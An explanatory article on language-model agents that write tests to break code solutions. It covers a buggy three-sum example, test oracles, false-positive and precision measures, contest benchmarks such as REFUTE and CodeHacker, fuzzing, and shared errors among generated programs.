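# Adversarial test-generating agents that try to break code solutions

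## What a test-writing attacker does and what a failing test shows

Programmers test code by running it on inputs for which they know the right result. Language models can now write both the code and the tests. In some agent systems, one model, the coder, writes or repairs code, and a second model, the attacker, writes a test meant to make the code fail. The system then runs the code on that test. Research papers also call the attacker a tester, a Test LLM or an adversary.

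Running a test usually shows within seconds whether the code fails it, but working out what the failure means takes longer because the attacker's test can be wrong just as easily as the code.

### The basic terms, and one function to try them on

The specification is the statement of what the code should do. For example, LeetCode, a website for practising programming problems, gives roughly this specification for a well-known exercise called three-sum: given a list of at least three whole numbers, return every triplet from three different positions that adds up to zero. The answer must not contain the same triplet twice. The order of the triplets, and of the numbers within them, does not matter.

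Here is an attempt that looks fine and isn't:

```python
def three_sum(nums):
    nums = sorted(nums)
    found = []
    for i, first in enumerate(nums):
        if i > 0 and first == nums[i - 1]:
            continue
        lo, hi = i + 1, len(nums) - 1
        while lo < hi:
            total = first + nums[lo] + nums[hi]
            if total < 0:
                lo += 1
            elif total > 0:
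                hi -= 1
            else:
                found.append([first, nums[lo], nums[hi]])
                lo += 1
                hi -= 1
    return found
```

The function sorts the numbers, picks the first number of a triplet, and moves two markers inward from the ends of the remaining list until they meet. The bug is in the last branch, where the function, after recording a match, moves each marker one step without skipping numbers equal to the ones it just used. On the input [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], it pairs -2 with the outer two 1s and records [-2, 1, 1], then steps inward, pairs -2 with the inner two 1s, and records the same triplet again.

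Only a fairly particular input exposes this mistake. With only three 1s, the markers meet after the first match and the answer is correct. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes catching a coder model making this mistake after the human-written tests had missed it.

A test is an input together with a check on the result. The check is usually an expected output, here -2, 1, 1. The oracle is whatever determines the correct result for an input. It could be a reference solution (a program that people accept as correct), a property that every right answer must satisfy (such as "no triplet appears twice"), or merely the attacker's own prediction. A test is valid if the specification permits its input and its check accepts every correct solution.

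That last condition needs care even in this small example. A correct program may return [1, -2, 1], so the check has to sort each triplet, and then the list of triplets, before comparing. Converting both answers to sets would also ignore order, but a set drops repeated elements, including the duplicate the test is meant to catch. A program that returns the duplicate would then pass along with the correct ones.

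Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, give a formal definition of a counterexample. Write $A$ for the program under attack, $A^{*}$ for a correct program, and $H(x)$ for the condition that the input $x$ meets the constraints in the specification. Then $x$ is a counterexample if

$$H(x) \text{ holds} \quad \text{and} \quad A(x) \neq A^{*}(x).$$

Their benchmark consists of wrong submissions to programming contests. A validator script checks the first condition and running both programs checks the second, so the attacker only has to supply $x$. The inequality works as written only when each input has a single correct output. They therefore removed 152 of their original 647 problems, which either accept several answers or require the program to interact with a grader. Three-sum also accepts several answers, so for that problem $\neq$ has to mean "differs by more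 than reordering".

A white-box attacker reads the code before picking $x$, while a black-box attacker sees only the specification. For the function above, a white-box attacker can notice the missing skip and deliberately build a list with four 1s. A black-box attacker has to consider that repeated values can cause bugs in general, and then happen to repeat them often enough.

### Origins

People were searching for inputs that break code before language models existed. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) described a tool for the programming language Haskell that tries a property the programmer says should always hold on 100 random inputs and prints any input that breaks it. In programming contests, people do the searching themselves. Under the Codeforces rules that Mike Mirzayanov set out, contestants who give up the right to resubmit a problem may read their rivals' solutions to it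 and propose an input to break one. The site ignores inputs that violate the problem's constraints. A successful "hack" earns 100 points and a failed one loses 50, so an attempt gains points on average only if it works more than one time in three. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) was an early use of model-written tests. It had one model write many candidate programs and many tests, grouped the programs that passed the same tests, and picked a program from the group with the best combination of tests passed and programs agreeing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, this raised the share of problems solved with a single answer from 47.0% to 65.8%. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses CodeT as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts the agreement idea to discard bad tests.

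### A failure is a disagreement

Suppose a reviewing model objects, in prose, that the three-sum function "mishandles repeated values, for instance four zeros". The function does mishandle repeated values, but the example is wrong, because on [0, 0, 0, 0] the function correctly returns [0, 0, 0] once. A reader has to trace the loop by hand to find that out, and another reader may trace it differently.

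If the model writes the same objection as a test, the test passes when run, and no human needs to see the complaint. The input [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] instead produces a failure that anyone can reproduce. Running the test therefore filters out false claims about what the code does, but not false claims about what it should do. A failing test proves only that the code and the test disagree, and either may be wrong.

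Claessen and Hughes found that errors were split roughly evenly between the test-input generators, the specifications and the programs. They give no counts, and human programmers wrote the specifications, so the proportions don't carry over to language models. They considered generator errors useless to discover because those errors provide no information about the program, but they valued finding specification errors, which exposed a programmer's misunderstanding of the code.

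A run can fail for reasons unrelated to the logic of the code or the test, such as a missing package or a script that calls the program the wrong way. *DualGauge* (2025), a system for benchmarking generated code, uses an agent to sort failed runs by cause. The system patches a broken environment and tries again, and it rewrites a broken harness, the script that feeds the program its input and captures the output. Only the remaining failures count against the code. Even when the environment and harness work, the test itself may be wrong, so the model in *TDD-Agent* (2026) looks for the cause of a failure and may then revise the code, the tests or both.

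Set broken environments aside, and assume the program gives the same output every time. Four combinations remain:

| | Valid test | Wrong test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Always passes | May fail, which is a false positive; may also pass by luck |
| Faulty code | Fails if the input triggers the fault, which is a real find; otherwise passes, which is a miss | May fail for a reason unrelated to the fault; may pass because the test contains the same mistake |

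A failure rules out only the top-left cell. A pass rules out nothing.

The bottom-right cell is hard to score. Suppose the faulty three-sum function fails the attacker's test because the test requires the triplets in a particular order. The code is faulty, so this is not strictly a false positive. But an engineer who reads the report learns nothing about the duplicate bug, and may change the order and leave the bug in place. A benchmark that only labels whole programs as correct or faulty will still credit the attacker.

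### Three ways to get the test wrong

Now repair the function, so that it skips equal values after each match, and attack it again.

The attacker might submit the two-number list [-1, 1] and expect an empty answer. The repaired function does return an empty list, but the input is invalid because the specification sets a minimum of three numbers. Another correct program could read the third number before its loop starts and crash on this input without breaking any requirement. The wording of the problem determines whether an input is legal. The version of three-sum in *Code-A1* sets no minimum length, so the empty list in its human-written tests is a legal input.

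The attacker might also choose a good input, [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], but expect the wrong output, [[-2, 1, 1], [-2, 1, 1]]. This is the worst of the three mistakes because the repaired function fails the test and the faulty original passes, so a coder that trusts the test will put the bug back in.

The attacker might copy an example from the problem statement, such as the input [-1, 0, 1, 2, -1, -4] with the expected output [[-1, -1, 2], [-1, 0, 1]]. The example is correct, but if the test checks whether the lists are exactly equal, a program that returns the same two triplets in the opposite order will fail. Such a test is over-specified because it requires a detail that the specification leaves open, and so it rejects some correct code.

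Different safeguards catch these mistakes. A validator script that checks the length of the list catches the illegal input, and running a trusted reference solution exposes the wrong expected output. The over-specified test can pass both checks, because its input is legal and a reference solution that sorts its numbers will probably return the triplets in the same order as the test's expected output. Catching this mistake requires a second correct solution that works differently or a careful reading of the specification.

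### Counting false alarms

A false positive, then, is a reported failure where the code is in fact correct. Three ratios describe how an attacker performs over many programs:

- The false-positive rate is the number of correct programs that get a failure report, divided by the number of all correct programs.
- Precision is the number of reported failures that are real bugs, divided by the number of all reported failures.
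- Recall is the number of faulty programs that the attacker exposes, divided by the number of all faulty programs.

People often confuse the first two measures, which can differ widely. For example, suppose an attacker has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and files at most one report per program. If it tests 1,000 programs, of which 200 are faulty, it exposes 160 of the faulty ones and wrongly reports 80 of the 800 correct ones, so its precision is 160 out of 240, or 67%. If a better coder wrote the 1,000 programs and only 50 were faulty, the same attacker would expose 40 and wrongly report 95, and its precision would drop to 30%. An engineer reading its reports would reasonably feel that the attacker had become much worse, even though it hadn't changed.

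Running more tests on each program also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, and the mistakes are independent, ten tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Recall is hard to measure in practice because it requires a stock of programs known to be faulty. One way to get them is to deliberately insert faults into copies of a program. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that a test suite detects. Deleting the skip from a correct three-sum function gives a mutant that behaves the same as the example above.

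Outside benchmarks, precision is often the only one of the three ratios that anyone can estimate, and estimating it takes human labour. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, on 100 Python packages. The agent inferred properties from the documentation and code, tested them, reviewed each failure, and filed 984 reports of the failures it still classed as bugs. Two authors judged a random sample of 50 from the 80% of reports that the model had scored highest, and concluded that 56% were valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%). Nobody knows how many of the tested modules were free of bugs, so neither the false-positive rate nor recall can be calculated.

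The two judges also found this difficult. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement was κ = 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the difficulty came from not knowing what the code's owners intended. One test checked that Easter fell on a Sunday, but the python-dateutil library returned other days for various years in the Julian calendar. Its maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendar systems differ, though they agreed it was confusing. Another report concerned LookupDict, a class in the requests library that inherits from Python's built-in dictionary type but does not behave like a dictionary. The test did fail as reported, but a maintainer had already responded to the same complaint in 2022, explaining that LookupDict was never supposed to work like a dictionary.

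## Finding an input that breaks the code

An attacker must first find an input that the specification permits and that makes the code fail. Much of the research on this step uses programming contests, where a precise problem statement and an official solution make it easy to check whether an input meets both conditions. The methods range from careful reading to brute force, and different methods suit different bugs.

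### Reading the code and writing one input

The most direct method is to read the code, guess where it goes wrong, and write an input that reaches that spot, such as the list with four 1s for the three-sum function. This takes as little as one model call, and the input is short enough for an engineer to check by hand.

The guess fails when the model traces the code incorrectly, so some systems make the attacker run something before it gives an answer. *Solvita* (2026) describes a contest-programming system with an attacker called the Hacker. If the Hacker's bug report is weak, the next prompt requires the model to call a tool, for example to run a script, before it gives a final report. A separate prompt then asks for a C++ program that prints exactly one test aimed at the reported bug.

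Writing a program to print even a single test is useful because contest problems often allow inputs of 100,000 numbers, and some bugs only appear at that size. A model can't reliably type out that many numbers, but it can easily write `print([-2] + [1] * 100000)`.

### Writing a program that generates inputs

A generator can also make random choices, so that each run gives a new input. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, used generators to build HardTests, a set of tests for 26,600 contest problems. Their system asks a model for inputs in four ways:

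- LLMGen: the model writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the problem statement.
- RPGen: the model works out the types, ranges and constraints of the input and writes a function that returns a random legal input. The system runs it 20 times.
- SPGen: if the answers fall into a few classes, such as Yes and No, the model writes one generator per class, and the system runs each ten times. SPGen replaces RPGen on these problems.
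- HackGen: the model describes flawed programs that someone might plausibly write, thinks of situations in which they would fail or run too slowly, and writes a generator for each situation. The system runs each of these ten times as well.

A variant of three-sum that only asks whether a zero-sum triplet exists shows why SPGen is needed. If a generator draws a few numbers from a wide range, the answer is almost always No, and a program that always prints No will pass. A generator that deliberately includes a zero-sum triplet catches that program immediately.

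Generators produce invalid inputs too, so He et al. have the model write a validator, and they discard any input it rejects. They also include the validator and a correct solution in the prompts for the generators, because they found that this made valid inputs more likely.

To get the expected outputs, the system runs up to eight human-written solutions on all the inputs. If two of the solutions give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the system uses the outputs they agree on as the expected ones.

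*HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on the same work, shows what each kind of generator adds. It takes programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, and measures what share of those that passed all the tests were correct. (The poster calls this share precision, but it concerns passes, whereas an attacker's precision concerns the failures it reports.) With LLMGen alone, the share was 42.4%. Adding the random and per-class generators raised it to 64.7%, and adding HackGen raised it to 79.2%. On the hardest problems the three figures were 8.0%, 47.7% and 55.9%, so most of the improvement there came from the first step, which added program-generated inputs to LLMGen's small handwritten ones.

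### Random testing against a slow, correct program

Random inputs are only useful if something can tell when the output is wrong. Contestants often write a second program that simply tries every possibility. It is too slow for large inputs but simple enough to trust, so they run both programs on small random inputs until the outputs differ. They call this stress testing. For three-sum it takes a few lines:

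```python
import random
from itertools import combinations

def brute_force(nums):
    return sorted({tuple(sorted(t))
                   for t in combinations(nums, 3) if sum(t) == 0})

def normal_form(answer):
    return sorted(tuple(sorted(t)) for t in answer)

while True:
    nums = [random.randint(-2, 2) for _ in range(5)]
    if normal_form(three_sum(nums)) != brute_force(nums):
        print(nums)
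        break
```

Random testing can find the bug without anyone understanding it, but the odds depend heavily on the range of numbers used. Of the 3,125 possible lists of five integers between -2 and 2, 76 make the faulty function return a duplicate. That is about one in 41, so a hundred tries will usually be enough. If the numbers instead range from -100,000 to 100,000, the chance falls to roughly one in two quadrillion, because the bug appears only when values repeat, and they almost never do in such a short list drawn from so wide a range.

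Stress testing is useful when a small input can expose the bug and someone can write a correct, slow program to compare against. It can't find a bug that appears only on inputs too large for the slow program. Without a second program, a tester can instead check that the code satisfies a property, as Maaz and colleagues do.

### Attacks on running time and hashing

Contest problems set a time limit, so a program that computes the right answer too slowly is still wrong. Random inputs tend to miss this kind of fault. He and colleagues give an example from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The problem describes a row of squares of varying heights. You can start on any square and keep stepping right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the largest possible number of steps.

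The naive program starts at each square in turn and walks as far as it can. With random heights, most walks end almost immediately, so the program is fast. HackGen produced a generator for a row of 100,000 squares whose heights descend from start to end. Every walk then continues to the end of the row, so the program takes about five billion steps.

Models have found it harder to construct inputs that make a program exceed its time limit than inputs that expose other faults. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) breaks down the results of 15 models by type of fault, and every model scored lower on programs that exceeded the time limit than on programs that crashed or gave wrong answers. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 20.9 on time limits and 42.0 on wrong answers. All 15 models are now old. An attack on running time is only worth trying when the specification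 states a limit, and the attacker should check that a good solution finishes in time on the same input, because a timeout alone shows only that the input is heavy.

Hashing offers an even more specialised target. Some programs save time by converting each string to a number, its hash, and comparing the numbers instead of the strings. If two different strings have the same hash, the program treats them as equal and may give a wrong answer. A common choice is the polynomial rolling hash, which turns a string with letter codes $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{L-1}$ into

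$$h(a) = \left(\sum_{j=0}^{L-1} a_j\, q^j\right) \bmod p.$$

A toy example uses $q = 10$ and $p = 97$ and numbers the letters from a = 1. Then "ka" gives 11 + 1 × 10 = 21, and "ab" gives 1 + 2 × 10 = 21, so the strings collide. Real programs use much larger constants, but these are often written in the source code, where a white-box attacker can read them.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, built an attacker with a module for such collisions. Two strings $a$ and $b$ collide when their difference $d = a - b$ satisfies

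$$\sum_{j} d_j\, q^j \equiv 0 \pmod p, \qquad |d_j| < 26, \qquad d \neq 0.$$

The module builds a lattice, a regular grid of integer vectors. Each vector holds a candidate difference $d$ and the remainder it leaves, with the remainder multiplied by a large weight so that any nonzero remainder makes the vector very long. An algorithm that searches for short vectors will therefore usually return a small difference with a remainder of zero. The module then constructs the two strings from that difference.

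For hashes without this structure, the module generates random strings until two of them collide. If there are $M$ possible hash values, about $1.18\sqrt{M}$ strings give an even chance of a collision. A 32-bit hash has about four billion values, so about 75,000 strings give an even chance, and twice as many make a collision very likely.

The module broke every submission the system used it on, but only about 0.4% of submissions used a rolling hash. It's worth having in a contest system that attacks thousands of programs, but probably not elsewhere.

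### REFUTE: how badly models did in early 2025

In February 2025, Sinha and colleagues released REFUTE, the benchmark their definition of a counterexample comes from. It consists of wrong contest submissions, and the best models could break fewer than one in ten. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how the researchers chose the submissions.

After removing problems with several correct answers or an interactive grader, they also dropped 92 problems with a difficulty rating below 1200, where mistakes are more likely to be trivial. That left 403 problems. For each one, they chose a submission that gave a wrong answer, ignoring those that were merely slow or used too much memory. They gave priority to submissions that had passed all the official tests before another contestant hacked them, and then to submissions that had passed many tests before failing, with a small bonus for expert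 authors.

They then removed submissions that random inputs could easily break. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model, wrote a random input generator from the problem statement alone, and the generator ran for up to a minute against each of the 403 submissions. It broke 58. They also removed 21 submissions with deliberately planted code that fails only on one unlikely constant, perhaps as bait for rival contestants. The remaining 324 submissions make up the benchmark, and the median one had passed 17 tests before it failed.

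The model receives the problem statement and an incorrect solution. It writes a script that must print an input within one minute. The system compares the solution's output on that input with the output of a correct program, which the model never sees.

| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Broken from one prompt | Broken when also shown the correct solution | Broken by an agent that can run code |
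|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | not reported | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.8% |

Sinha and colleagues estimated the first column from each model's reported contest rating and the difficulty of the problems, rather than having the models solve them. The comparison between solving and breaking is also a bit unfair, because they picked submissions that were hard to break. The best model of the time achieved about 9% on bugs that had already survived a lot of testing, so that figure is not a success rate on ordinary faulty code.

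The agents could run code up to ten times before submitting a script. This eliminated illegal inputs for both DeepSeek models, which had produced 45 and 36 of them from a single prompt, but only DeepSeek-R1 broke noticeably more programs. Getting the format right was therefore not the main obstacle. The researchers also could not use the problem's difficulty, the author's rating, or the number of tests a submission had passed to predict whether a model would break it.

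Showing a model the correct solution barely helped either, but running that solution in a search helped much more. Sinha and colleagues also told the models to stress-test the code by writing a random generator and a slow program meant to be correct, then comparing outputs for up to two minutes. Success rates stayed low, at 8.3% for o3-mini and 4.0% for both DeepSeek models. On average, 35% of attempts ended with an input that was not a counterexample, and in 86% of those cases the cause was an error in the model's slow program.

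DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1% when the search used the official solution instead of the model's own. By its rating, DeepSeek-V3 could solve only about a tenth of these problems, yet it beat the best single result of o3-mini, a much stronger programmer. The researchers report no o3-mini figure for this version of the search. Anyone with a trusted program to compare against, such as the old version of a function they are rewriting, should let the attacker run it many times and not just paste it into the prompt.

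### CodeHacker: a 2026 attacker

CodeHacker, by Shi and colleagues, attacks a similar kind of target with newer models. Before the main attack begins, the attacker tests the judging by trying to break the system's validator and its checker, which decides whether an output is correct.

The system attacks the validator with illegal inputs that should fail and with odd but legal inputs that should pass. If the validator misjudges an input, the model is shown that input and rewrites the validator. This repeats until several attacks in a row fail. The system attacks the checker in the same way, using wrong outputs that look right and correct outputs that look unusual. Since the model could be mistaken about what is correct, the system uses only tiny inputs when testing the checker, requires step-by-step reasoning, and has a separate model audit the result. Human experts repaired the tools in fewer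 than 5% of cases, mostly for hard problems where checking an answer is itself an algorithmic challenge.

The existing validators contained mistakes. One problem allowed memory blocks of size $2^b$ with $b \ge 0$, but its validator required $b \ge 1$ and so rejected legal tests with the smallest block. Another problem limited a social network to 100,000 friendships, but its validator allowed about two million. A correct program could run out of time on such an input.

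Once the tools are ready, the system's Code Analyst reads the submission and looks for weaknesses. It can run the program on tiny probe inputs, and it can use Python to count worst-case operations or check whether a value would overflow 64 bits. Three generators then produce the attack. The first makes inputs with maximum size or extreme structure, the second follows the analyst's plan, and the third searches for hash collisions. Shi and colleagues call the first generator "stress test", but contestants use that term differently. A hack counts if the validator accepts the input, the official solution passes and the target fails.

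DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded on 64.8% of targets, GPT-5-Mini on 51.4% and Gemini 3.0 Flash on 35.7%. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped to 23.8% with its reasoning mode switched off. Expert programmers examined a random sample of 600 successful attacks and found that all the inputs were legal and broke their targets.

Some of the difference between REFUTE's 9% and CodeHacker's 65% a year later surely comes from better models, but the targets differ too much to tell what share. CodeHacker's targets had passed a public set of tests that Shi and colleagues describe as weak, and then failed the official tests. Nobody had removed targets that a random generator could break. CodeHacker also counted crashes and exceeded time limits as successes, while REFUTE accepted only wrong answers.

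Shi and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5-Mini, removing one part at a time. Without the loop that lets the attacker revise a failed input, the success rate fell from 51.4% to 46.6%. It fell to 49.9% without the analyst and to 50.1% without the generator for extreme inputs. Switching between two models, or between reasoning and no reasoning, changed the results far more, which suggests that the underlying model matters more than the other parts of the system.

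### When nobody has written down the rules

Contest attackers have a complete problem statement, and the researchers choose only targets that are known to be wrong. Testers of ordinary software rarely have either advantage. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) addresses this harder situation. It defines a logic bug as a conflict between what software does and the implicit rules, or invariants, that should govern it. Such bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for.

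Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that the experiment used 21 known bugs from four projects: nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The model received the unfixed code and had three runs per bug. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, which the researchers scored only after the run had ended. A bug counted as found if any input produced a different output or return value in the fixed and unfixed versions.

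The researchers compared four methods, all using Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests suspected bugs. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to show step by step that the code obeys its rules. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Symbolic execution runs it on algebraic symbols instead of concrete values, then solves for inputs that would reach a given point in the code. The model received only the code in the blind trials, while in the informed trials the researchers also specified which rule the code violated.

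| Method | Bugs found blind, out of 21 | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution driven by a model | 0 | 13 by reading the source; the engine confirmed 2 |

Once the model knew the rule, it could almost always construct an input that broke it, but working out which rule to doubt was hard. Help Net Security quotes the researchers as calling "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" a continuing challenge. The REFUTE results fit this reasonably well. The models in that study had the whole specification, but nothing pointed them to the part the code got wrong, and help with running code or formatting inputs made little difference. Those models were far weaker, however, so they may also have struggled to construct inputs.

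This is a reason for anyone building an attacker to collect documentation, comments and old bug reports and turn them into explicit rules before generating tests. The gain will be smaller than the jump from 11 to 20, because the informed trials supplied only the one rule that mattered. An engineer checking new code can at best supply a long list of rules, most of which the code obeys.

The scoring is clever because it needs no expected output, but an input could earn credit without triggering the bug if the fix also changed unrelated behaviour. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the rule. The score also doesn't penalise a model for inputs that revealed nothing, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

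#### Did the models remember the bugs?

The bugs had been public for up to ten years, so a model might have read about them in training. To check, the researchers asked nine models about all 21 bugs without showing them the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled none. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to remember three, but it claimed to remember made-up bugs about as often. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024, and at most one of the 11 disclosed later.

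So memory is a concern for the newer models. The most useful evidence comes from the nine bugs that no model recognised. In blind code review, Sonnet 4.5 found none of them, Opus 4.5 found one, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found five. Across all 21 bugs, the same models found one, five and 15, respectively. The newer models therefore still did better on the unrecognised bugs, though nine is a very small sample.

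Mythos 5.2 did better on the other 12 bugs, finding ten of them. This could be due to memory, but perhaps the better-known bugs are just easier to find, since Opus 4.5 recalled nothing and still found four of the 12, against one of the nine. The recall test can't settle this, because a model that fails to name a bug when asked might still recognise it in the code.

#### Is fuzzing finished?

Zero and one out of 21 are poor results for fuzzing, but other evidence shows that it still works when the fuzzer has something to detect. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google regularly runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Over six months, the model-based BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped, but that method of counting tends to underestimate overlap, and separate experiments put it at about 60%. Either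 way, each tool found a substantial number of bugs that the other missed.

A fuzzer can also look for logic bugs if someone turns the code's rules into checks inside the program. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a system in which a model infers the rules the code should obey and writes them down. The fuzzer then gets credit for inputs that come closer to violating a rule, whereas an ordinary fuzzer looks for crashes. Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs than leading agent systems on two security benchmarks. Anthropic's fuzzing trial used a different setup on different bugs, so its result of zero doesn't contradict this one, but the two together make it hard to blame fuzzing itself for the zero.

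Models have also made fuzzers much easier to write. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes how models wrote an entire fuzzer for a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, without the writer reading any of the code. After each bug, the model adjusted the fuzzer so that it wouldn't keep finding the same one. It also shrank each failing input, often for an hour or more, which makes the bug report easier for an engineer to read.

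### What the attacker gains from seeing the code

Some attacks are practically impossible without seeing the code. Nobody will guess the two constants in a rolling hash from the problem statement. A bug that depends on an odd implementation choice is similarly hard to find, because without the code there is no reason to expect any particular input to fail.

A black-box attacker can still break a surprising number of programs by imagining the mistakes that people usually make. In HackGen, the model invents flawed programs and never sees the ones it will later have to catch. In REFUTE's filtering step, a random generator written from the problem statement alone broke 14% of the submissions, which the researchers had picked for their subtlety. Models that could read the remaining submissions still failed to break more than 90% of them, so access to the code does not guarantee success.

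A clean comparison would use the same attacker and the same programs, and vary only whether the attacker sees the code. Neither the REFUTE nor the CodeHacker experiments did this. Removing CodeHacker's analyst lowered its performance by 1.5 percentage points, but that removes one stage of analysis and doesn't hide the submission from the system. The effect of training an attacker with or without the code is a separate question.

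Cost may decide the choice of method more often than success rate does. He et al. report that their tests cost $0.23 per problem, and the same tests can then judge any number of programs. A white-box attacker has to start again for each program it reads. If a coder produces fifty candidate solutions, it makes sense to run a shared set of generated inputs first and use the white-box attacker only on the candidates that pass.

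If the attacker reads the code and also writes the expected output, it may copy the code's bug into that output. CodeHacker avoids this by having the attacker supply only the input and taking the expected output from the official solution.

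## Working out the correct answer for that input

CodeHacker can take its expected outputs from official solutions because its targets come from programming contests. Most software has no official solution, so the attacker needs another oracle. The table lists seven, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Oracle | What it needs | What it can't detect | How it causes a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
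| Reference solution | A program that people accept as correct | Mistakes the reference also makes | The reference settles a point the specification leaves open |
| Slow brute-force program | A simple program that tries every possibility | Bugs that appear only on large inputs | The slow program is wrong |
| Agreement among solutions | Several separately written programs | Mistakes most of them make | The majority is wrong |
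| Previous version of the code | An older version that accepts the same input | Bugs the old version already had | Someone changed the behaviour on purpose |
| Property | A rule every correct output obeys | Wrong outputs that obey the rule | Nobody intended the rule |
| Crash | Only the code itself | Wrong outputs returned without an error | The code was right to raise an error |
| Attacker's own prediction | A specification | Bugs the prediction repeats | The model misreads or miscalculates |

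The order is only a rough guide. A well-chosen property can be more reliable than a vote among poor programs.

### A reference solution or a brute-force program

A reference solution gives an expected output for any permitted input, but it doesn't show that the input is permitted, so the attacker still needs a validator. In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) accept an input if their reference programs run successfully on it and agree on the output, but they note that this doesn't prove the input meets every written constraint.

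A reference can also settle questions that the specification leaves open. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), agents wrote versions of a program that decides from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. The specification didn't make clear which of two complementary angles to compute. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, but the program compares numbers with a small tolerance, so the two methods give different answers in extremely close cases. The reference used one angle and some programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the other, so the experiment counted those programs as wrong.

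Without a reference solution, the next best choice is a slow program that tries every possibility. When a model writes that program, mistakes in it cause false alarms, as they often did in REFUTE. Suppose the slow three-sum program mistakenly lets a triplet use the same position twice. On [-2, 1, 3] it returns [-2, 1, 1], so a correct function fails the test because it returns nothing.

### Agreement, and why solutions share errors

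Several untrusted programs can vote on the answer. HardTests uses a form of this, accepting an output when two human-written solutions agree on it. Voting helps less when the programs make the same mistakes.

Take five solutions that each give the right answer 70% of the time, with independent errors. At least three of them are right with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3 + 0.7^5 \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 \approx 0.84.$$

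If they share all their errors, they are all right or all wrong together, and the figure stays at 70%.

Shared errors also make a unanimous vote misleading. If errors are independent, all five solutions are right about 17% of the time and all five are wrong about 0.2% of the time, so a unanimous answer is almost certainly correct. If errors are fully shared, every vote is unanimous and 30% are wrong. An engineer can't tell from one unanimous vote whether the errors are independent or shared.

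*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured where real solutions fall between these extremes. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests, for example, the expected number is 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance.

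They then simulated majority votes and calculated what share of the improvement expected from independent errors appeared. Sets of three programs from the same model achieved 27% of it, and sets of five achieved 24%. Mixing models raised both figures to 44%. In the example above, where independent errors would add 14 points, five solutions from one model would reach about 73% and a mixed set about 76%. These estimates are rough because the study scored a vote as correct only if it passed every test for a problem.

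An attacker tends to pick edge cases, where the average overlap score was 3.39, compared with 2.04 on ordinary inputs (zero means independence). Part of this increase is an artefact, because the score grows with the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests but about 21 edge cases. After correcting for this, the correlation is roughly 0.7 on ordinary inputs and a bit under 0.8 on edge cases, so edge cases still seem worse, but by less than in the raw scores.

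Solutions from one model probably share errors because the model keeps returning to the same plan. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of C++ programs from the same model scored 0.76, and pairs from different models scored 0.55. The researchers also read about 650 partly correct programs and found that many failures that looked different had the same cause. In one problem, 254 programs ran out of time on the same large inputs because they took one step at a time instead of using a direct formula. Four models had written 209 of them. Asking the models for an unconventional solution made little difference.

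Using different models doesn't remove the problem either. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people write the same missile program independently, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. On a million random inputs, at least two of their 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

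The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The circle through all three can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), it has a radius of 13, while the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5. Many programs made this mistake, in all three programming languages and from several different agents. A vote among programs that share the mistake will return the wrong answer with high agreement.

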